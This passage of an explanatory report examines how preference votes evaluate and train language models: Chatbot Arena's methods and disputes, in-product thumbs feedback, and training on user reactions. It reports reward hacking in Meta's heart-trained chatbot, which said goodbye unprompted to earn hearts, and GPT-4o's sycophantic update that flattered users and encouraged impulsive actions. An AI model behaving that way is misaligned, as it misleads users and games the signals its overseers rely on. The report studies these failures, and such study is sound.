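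The correction changed several models' ranks substantially. The table shows their ranks before and after it, for all prompts and for those Arena classed as hard.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

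The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most, so style seems to explain much of their earlier success. Their corrected ranks may still be wrong, however. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer can also be a better one, for instance when it sets out each step of a reasoning problem. In such cases, the correction removes some credit that the model deserved. To separate the effects of length and quality properly, researchers would have to vary the length of answers in an experiment, which LMSYS said it hoped to do.

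Arena has since used the same technique for other influences on votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to the emotional tone of answers. In battles that begin in direct chat, Arena found that voters favored the answer on the left and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term to the formula for each effect. In early August 2025, Arena launched a leaderboard for models that search the web. Later that month, it made scores without style control the default there because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently.

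### Evidence that the votes are informative

The main published check on the quality of the votes dates from Arena's first year. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again. These experts did not know which model wrote each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

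The original voters agreed with individual experts on 73% to 83% of battles. The experts agreed with each other on 90% of the battles against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5. The researchers attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. If a voter and an expert had chosen independently, each picking GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on roughly 67% to 75% of battles, ignoring ties. In one of the four comparisons, the actual agreement rate was no higher than independent choices would have produced.

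The overall win rates are stronger evidence. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 81% of battles, and the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. Voters preferred it to GPT-3.5 in 76% of battles, and the experts did so in 83% and 89%. Voters therefore picked the same winner as the experts but by a smaller margin, as one would expect if some of their votes were random mistakes, which shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. However, GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents, so the study provides little evidence about the close contests at the top of today's leaderboard.

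### Who votes, and on what

Arena is now far larger. In January, the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In June, Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users.

Each leaderboard uses only a fraction of those votes. The text leaderboard showed 5.8 million votes on 339 models on April 11, 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026). The larger total presumably also includes votes on images, video and code, comparisons of named models, and votes that the filters removed.

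Little has been published about the voters. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. About a quarter of users work in software, according to Summify's machine-written summary of an interview with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive. In the 2024 data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. These figures don't cover voters' ages, incomes or education. People who vote often have more influence because the fit counts votes rather than voters, although the 2025 policy limited daily votes from each internet address.

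Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medicine, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns. About a third of prompts now qualify for Arena's "hard" category, and 5.5% qualify for its "expert" category, which Arena introduced in November 2025 for especially specific prompts that need deep reasoning.

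The mix of prompts affects the ranking because a model's lead varies by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on recommending films. If more visitors had asked about films, GPT-4's overall lead would have been smaller.

The overall ranking therefore reflects the preferences of people who choose to visit a free comparison site, probably with a larger share of programmers and English speakers than the general public. They ask their own questions and vote for the answers they like, often without checking the facts. The ranking is weaker evidence about specialist work or about company software that uses models without a chat window, and Chiang and colleagues did not try to measure safety. Someone choosing a model for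 legal or medical questions can instead use the separate leaderboards Arena now publishes for eight groups of occupations, though each is based on fewer votes.

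## How Arena's rankings have been distorted, and the replies

Arena's leaderboard influences funding, product launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch (2026), so AI companies have a strong incentive to rank highly. The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh, Nan and colleagues published in April 2025. They examined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, and argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models.

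### Testing many versions and publishing one

Before releasing a model, a company can enter several versions of it on Arena under code names. Visitors vote on them as usual, Arena privately gives the company the scores, and the company chooses which version to release. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including Arena's leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic labs. These counts are estimates because models can be wrong about who made them.

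Publishing only the best score helps a company even if all its versions are equally good. Every score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores probably belongs to one of the luckier versions. If a version meets evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, its score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes. The best of two equal versions will on average score 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54, the best of 27 about 2, and the best of 50 about 2.25. In Arena points, that gives:

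| Votes per version | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +6 | +17 | +22 | +25 |
| 3,000 | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | +2 | +5 | +7 | +8 |

In its published reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and called it minimal. The table gives 14 for that case. Ties probably explain some of the difference, because they make scores less noisy. The effect of 11 points on a model's rank depends on how close the scores are. In the sample ranking from July 2025, only 18 points separated fourth place from tenth, so a gain of 11 could move a model up several places.

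Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. In one passage, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing twenty adds about 50. Arena objected that the result depended on how widely the versions' scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The best of ten versions would gain 100 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the sample ranking.

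The researchers also tested Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is somewhat larger than chance alone would usually produce.

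Arena's better argument is that new votes reduce the error caused by luck. Suppose the top-scoring of 50 versions starts 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. If those votes stay in the calculation, another 3,000 will halve the error, and 27,000 will reduce it to little more than a point. New votes don't remove real differences between versions, but Arena sees no harm in those because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that a version chosen because it pleases Arena's voters may not be the best one for other purposes.

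The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that only some companies knew about. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as Arena had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also promised in that reply that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple versions, so the existing rules evidently had not made this clear.

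### Who gets the data

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's received 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%. Arena disputed the 8.9% figure, saying that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, since the open-weight and fully open-source shares add up to 38.6%.

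On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that its policy is to show the best models more often. Extra battles do not raise a model's score, but they give its developer more of the visitors' prompts to train on. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to the model, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Old prompts are useful partly because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

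To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% of them from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

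Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. However, that correlation was measured on models not trained specifically for this comparison, and it could be weaker for models that were. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data improves a model's answers to Arena's prompts, but how large the gain would be with human voters is unknown. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that a high rank can mislead. The Decoder describes one critic who found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use, even though it ranked much lower and small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top.

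The third complaint about data concerned the retirement of models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with 11–12% of open ones. Retirement can distort scores when visitors' questions change. The researchers simulated four models and two types of task, with the second becoming more common halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of all four, because its record reflected only the earlier mix of tasks. Retirement can also break the chain of shared opponents that the Bradley–Terry model needs to compare models that never face each other. The researchers demonstrated both problems with invented data but did not measure how much either had distorted Arena's ranking.

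### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta had just released. When they tried the released model, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta told reporters that the ranked version was optimized for chat and that the company experimented with many versions. Heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions.

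Within days, Arena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to voters (Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site, and promised to change its rules. Neowin reported that the public version then ranked below rivals that were months old.

Visitors apparently preferred the chattier model, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the votes. The ranking misled people because it was for a model they could not download. The case also shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model to voters' tastes. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* links the episode to private testing, noting that one provider tested 27 versions before publishing a model that took second place.

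### Dishonest votes

Two studies examined whether dishonest voting could change a ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could move a leading model up or down if a site lacked adequate defences. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of new votes could change a ranking even when 1.7 million had already been cast. Both teams ran simulations based on past votes rather than manipulating the live leaderboard, and both warned Arena in late summer 2024.

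Arena already had vote limits, a test for abnormal voters and protection against automated voting. It worked with the first team on further defences, including user accounts and reCAPTCHA, which checks that a visitor is human. The team concluded that these made manipulation substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues tested several defences of their own and still saw a need for stronger ones.

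Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Outsiders can't easily check this. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data, so researchers can't see how many there were or how many the filters missed. The studies show that the ranking was vulnerable, but not that anyone had exploited it.

### How few votes decide first place

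A ranking can also depend on a handful of honest votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the change.

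In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The two removed votes were the second-place version's losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Surprising results like these move the fitted scores most, but one vote still has little effect. For a model with 5,000 battles, removing a loss that had a 10% chance of happening would raise its score by roughly 0.15 points. Two votes can therefore change first place only if the leading models have almost identical scores.

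Huang and colleagues repeated the test on other sets of human votes:

| Source of the votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench consists of 80 carefully written questions, with experts as judges. The researchers suggest that these features made its ranking sturdier. Expert judging cannot fully explain this, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy when language models judged the answers; changing first place required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the leaders are further apart. Rankings that don't rely on amateur voters can also be fragile. In a ranking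 of NBA teams, removing 17 of 109,892 game results changed first place.

These are worst cases, since the researchers chose the votes that mattered most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. However, Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

It makes sense to treat models with nearly equal scores as tied, which Arena's confidence intervals and rank spreads already encourage. But intervals don't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model lost its sole first place after a few votes were removed, even in a ranking that accounted for the intervals. They recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and have someone review the votes more closely.

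### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. By June 2026 it had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, more than three times the December figure (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur. A large customer unhappy with Arena could presumably cut its spending quickly.

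Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In March, TechCrunch asked the founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when companies they rank are also their backers. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

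Arena presents neutrality as its purpose. In its October announcement, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect. At the same time, Arena released an alignment leaderboard that measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places.

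Arena's paid service raises a concern because Arena decides which models appear more often, when to retire them and how many private versions to accept, and these decisions now affect paying customers. None of the studies described here accuses Arena of changing a score for a customer. The private testing that Singh and colleagues documented took place before Arena had a paid service, so payments for that service cannot explain it. Arena publishes its ranking code but only part of its data, and Singh and colleagues found that the released data omitted private battles. Outsiders can therefore check the formula more easily than the votes behind a current rank.

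### What Arena conceded, disputed and fixed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes. The policy that Arena published in April 2026 adopts one of them fully.

| Requested change | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Scores of unreleased models stay private, and companies can withdraw those models during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions per company | No fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity |
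| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances, with adjustments that can favor new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena no longer lets a company stop a test of a model that is already public, and it publishes the score. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it would mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and would remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The 2026 policy extends the label to every model tested anonymously before release, and keeps the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Readers can tell from the label that a score may be lucky, but not how many versions the company tried.

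The Llama 4 problem has the clearest fix. Arena lists only models that are available to the public or about to be. If a company wants a score before a model's general release, it must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release, and make that version public within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ.

Arena conceded that its rules on customized models and its records of retired models needed improvement, and it accepted that it should guard against dishonest votes. It still disputes that it favored large companies, that private testing raises scores by much, and that the training experiment's results apply to its live leaderboard. Companies may still test many versions and publish only one, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

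## Choice prompts and thumbs inside chat products

People visit Arena to compare models, but they open ChatGPT or Claude to do something else, such as write an email or fix a program, so a request for feedback interrupts them. ChatGPT occasionally answers a message with two responses side by side and asks, "Which response do you prefer?" Cai and Li (2025) call this feature comparison mode in *Users as Annotators*. Google's AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, has a similar feature called Inline Preference Voting. The site also has a mode called Build Arena, in which users vote on apps that models have built.

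Most chat products also let users rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's interface as of May 2023, when clicking a thumb opened a comment box. Users could also request a new version of a response, and ChatGPT then asked whether it was better, worse or the same. Their answer was a pairwise comparison with a tie option. But people who request another version are usually unhappy with the first, so these comparisons came from an unrepresentative sample of conversations.

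Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows users a broader question: "How is Claude doing this session?" The answer rates the whole session, so it does not show which responses were good or bad.

### What companies may do with the answers

If people who have opted out of training give feedback on a ChatGPT response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI gives thumbs as its example of feedback and does not mention side-by-side prompts, though choosing a response presumably counts too. Opting out does not remove the thumbs buttons, as one user reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*

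Organizations have more control. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Its Playground, where developers test models, shows a thumbs-down button only if the organization has turned on feedback sharing. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' conversations by default either. But when a user clicks a thumb, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off for everyone in the organization.

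For side-by-side comparisons in AI Studio, Google records the conversation, any uploaded files, both responses, the user's choice, and which model generated each response. Google's *Feedback* policy allows the company to use all of this to develop its machine-learning technology. Google describes feedback as always voluntary, but the policy mentions no way to stop the comparisons from appearing.

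Claude Code's survey has the narrowest terms for data use. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company records only the user's rating or choice of "Dismiss", and cannot use it to train models. Claude Code may then ask, in a separate question, to see the session transcript. If the user agrees, it removes passwords of recognizable types and uploads the rest of the conversation and source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and cannot train on them either. Users can refuse, permanently turn off the transcript question, turn off the whole survey, or set how often it appears.

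| Feature | What the company records | Can it be used for training? | Can users refuse or switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT feedback | The feedback and the conversation | Yes, even after opting out of training | Users can ignore it, but the thumbs remain visible |
| Google AI Studio votes and thumbs | The conversation, files, responses and choice | Yes | Users can decline, but the policy mentions no off switch |
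| Thumbs in Claude's commercial plans | The conversation and its settings | Yes | Plan owners can remove the buttons |
| Claude Code session survey | Only the rating | No | Users can dismiss it, disable it or change its frequency |
| Hearts in Meta's chatbot | The heart and the conversation around it | Yes, Meta has trained models on them | Users have to press and hold a response to give one |

These terms also affect which conversations companies learn from. Google tells users not to give feedback on conversations that contain confidential or personal information. Careful ChatGPT users have the same reason to avoid the thumbs buttons, so feedback probably underrepresents conversations about medical, legal and company matters.

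### How few people answer

Researchers often repeat a vendor's estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback with thumbs, and later papers have made the figure look better established than it is. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users. *DRIFT*'s only source for it is a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that sells analysis of how people use language models. Nebuly's business depends on companies wanting more feedback than thumbs provide. In February 2025, the notice for a talk by another Nebuly employee, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025), put the figure at "less than 1%".

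In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 Google developers who regularly used an internal coding assistant. The developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and left about 200 thumbs. Only 0.6% of messages and 2% of conversations received one.

The share of *users* who leave a thumb is a different quantity. The 372 developers left two hundred thumbs, or about one for every two developers. If the thumbs had been spread at random, roughly four in ten developers would have left at least one. The real share could be much lower if a few enthusiasts left most of them. A figure such as 1–3% therefore means little without a unit and a period of time.

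Heart reactions are even rarer. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a Love reaction. Users have to press and hold a message to react, which takes more effort than clicking a visible button, and a heart expresses only approval.

All these figures concern feedback that people volunteer. A side-by-side prompt presumably gets a higher response rate because it puts the question in front of them, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

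### Why the missing answers matter

With hundreds of millions of users, feedback on even 0.1% of messages makes a large dataset. A low response rate does harm mainly because the decision to click often depends on the user's opinion, so the people who answer are not a random sample. *DRIFT* argues that people who give feedback tend to hold strong opinions, positive or negative. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes earlier research in which thumbs and short comments were noisy and mostly amounted to accepting or rejecting a response.

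Suppose a model satisfies 70% of its users. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.3% of the time, and dissatisfied users, who have more reason to complain, click thumbs-down 1.5% of the time. Of every 100,000 responses, 210 receive a thumbs-up and 450 a thumbs-down. Only 32% of the feedback is positive, even though most users are satisfied. Collecting ten times as much feedback would not change that percentage.

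A company can still use thumbs to compare two models if people's habits of clicking stay the same. But a model can also change those habits, as the last row of this invented example shows:

| Model | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 32% |
| More useful | 80% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 44% |
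| Equally useful but friendlier | 70% | 0.45% | 1.5% | 41% |

The friendlier model makes satisfied people more likely to click, but it doesn't satisfy more people than the original. Its thumbs ratings still improve almost as much as those of the more useful model. A developer who trains on thumbs rewards both changes and can't distinguish them using the ratings alone.

Feedback also varies with the type of person and conversation. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users to study who gives feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. They recruited participants through technology forums, social media and a paid research panel, which may explain some of the imbalance. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the chatbot. A model trained on hearts therefore learns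 mostly from those situations, but developers then apply it to programming questions and tax advice.

### What Meta learned from hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with continued use of the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day responses that received a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis accounted for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but it can't show that pleasing people enough to earn a heart made them return.

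The team built a dataset of 1 million responses, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They raised the share of responses with a heart from one in a thousand, the rate in ordinary use, to one in ten so that the model would see more positive examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict whether a response would get a heart. This reward model overestimates the probability of a heart in ordinary use because hearts were so common in its training data, but it can still predict which of two responses is more likely to get one.

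People rarely give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering the training data helped little. The team left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the problem.

To check the predictions, the researchers took ten versions of Meta's chatbot that were not trained to earn hearts. They used the reward model to score each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a close relationship. Meta could therefore estimate, before releasing a new version, whether it would get more hearts.

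The team then used the reward model to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Llama generated four responses to each prompt, and training favored the one with the highest score. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
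|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person sends many prompts.

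The gains came mainly from tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The paper's introduction describes the 28% increase as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but in its results helpfulness fell substantially at that setting and safety fell somewhat at both settings.

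Training on hearts also taught the models to say goodbye more. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, since people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the most weight on hearts overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

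Goodbyes had been a sign of a satisfied user, but training led the model to use them to get hearts. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn credit at the natural end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. They did not test this, and instead limited the problem by giving hearts less weight.

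### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. After seeing how the model behaved, it changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

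OpenAI initially explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

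OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. It also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs. Thumbs therefore probably contributed to the problem, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

User feedback also affected the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the automated tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive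 signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same type of feedback as the training. If people tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs becomes more agreeable and also scores better on a test that counts thumbs. Side-by-side comparisons don't solve the problem, since a person can sincerely prefer the flattering answer when choosing. An independent test for flattery could have detected the change, and OpenAI promised to add one. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings were good.

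OpenAI still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI had earlier combined responses that ChatGPT users flagged as untrue with other labelled comparisons, and used them to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. Those users were reporting a specific fault that didn't depend on whether they felt flattered. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the April update.

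### Detecting careless users

With a side-by-side prompt, the company decides when to ask, so the question reaches people whether or not they have strong feelings about the responses. But a busy user may click either response just to continue. Companies can catch careless annotators by including questions with known answers or repeating a question. They can't easily do this with users, who write their own prompts and expect to get on with their work.

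Cai and Li propose a way to identify careless users from their choices alone. Suppose a company always takes one response from model A and the other from model B, without telling users which is which. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which A's response is truly better, meaning the rate at which people who judge carefully prefer it. Each user has an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\eta$ the user makes a real judgment, and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of choosing A is then $\eta\mu + (1-\eta)/2$, which rearranges to

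$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time. A user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and one who always clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is the same formula with $\eta$ fixed at 0.9 for everyone, while Cai and Li let $\eta$ differ from user to user.

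The method works only if the two models differ in quality. When both responses come from the same model, neither is more likely to be better, so $\mu$ is 0.5. The term in brackets is then zero, and the formula gives 50% for every value of $\eta$. Someone who reads both responses closely and someone who clicks at random will each choose A about half the time, so the totals can't be used to tell them apart.

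#### How the algorithm estimates attentiveness

A company can't observe users' attentiveness, and it doesn't know in advance how many users are careless. Cai and Li use expectation–maximization, a standard method for estimating such hidden quantities. The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It then calculates how probable each level of attentiveness is for each user, given that guess and the user's choices. Next, it revises the guess to fit the results for all users, and it repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

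For example, suppose the current guess is that 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and 20% have an attentiveness of 0.2. With $\mu$ at 0.74, the attentive group should choose A about 74% of the time and the careless group about 55%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for a user who has made 50 comparisons:

| Times the user chose A | Probability of being in the attentive group |
|---|---|
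| 25 of 50 | 1% |
| 30 of 50 | 38% |
| 35 of 50 | 97% |

If these probabilities average 70% over all users, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the attentive group's share of users from 80% to 70%. It also re-estimates how attentive each group is, then repeats the process. It never uses the content of the prompts or responses.

The example uses 50 comparisons because a few choices provide very little information. Even after 50, chance typically moves a user's share of A choices by about 7 percentage points. The resulting error in a direct estimate of $\eta$ is about 0.15 when $\mu$ is 0.98, about 0.3 when $\mu$ is 0.74, and 1.4 when $\mu$ is 0.55, which is wider than the whole range of possible values. Many people may never answer 50 choice prompts, so a company would have to limit the method to its most active respondents or accept very uncertain estimates.

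#### Why the choices alone are not enough

Imagine that users choose A 60% of the time. Perhaps A is better in 60% of cases and everyone is fully attentive:

$$\frac{1}{2} + 1 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.6.$$

Or perhaps A is always better, but users pay attention only a fifth of the time:

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.6.$$

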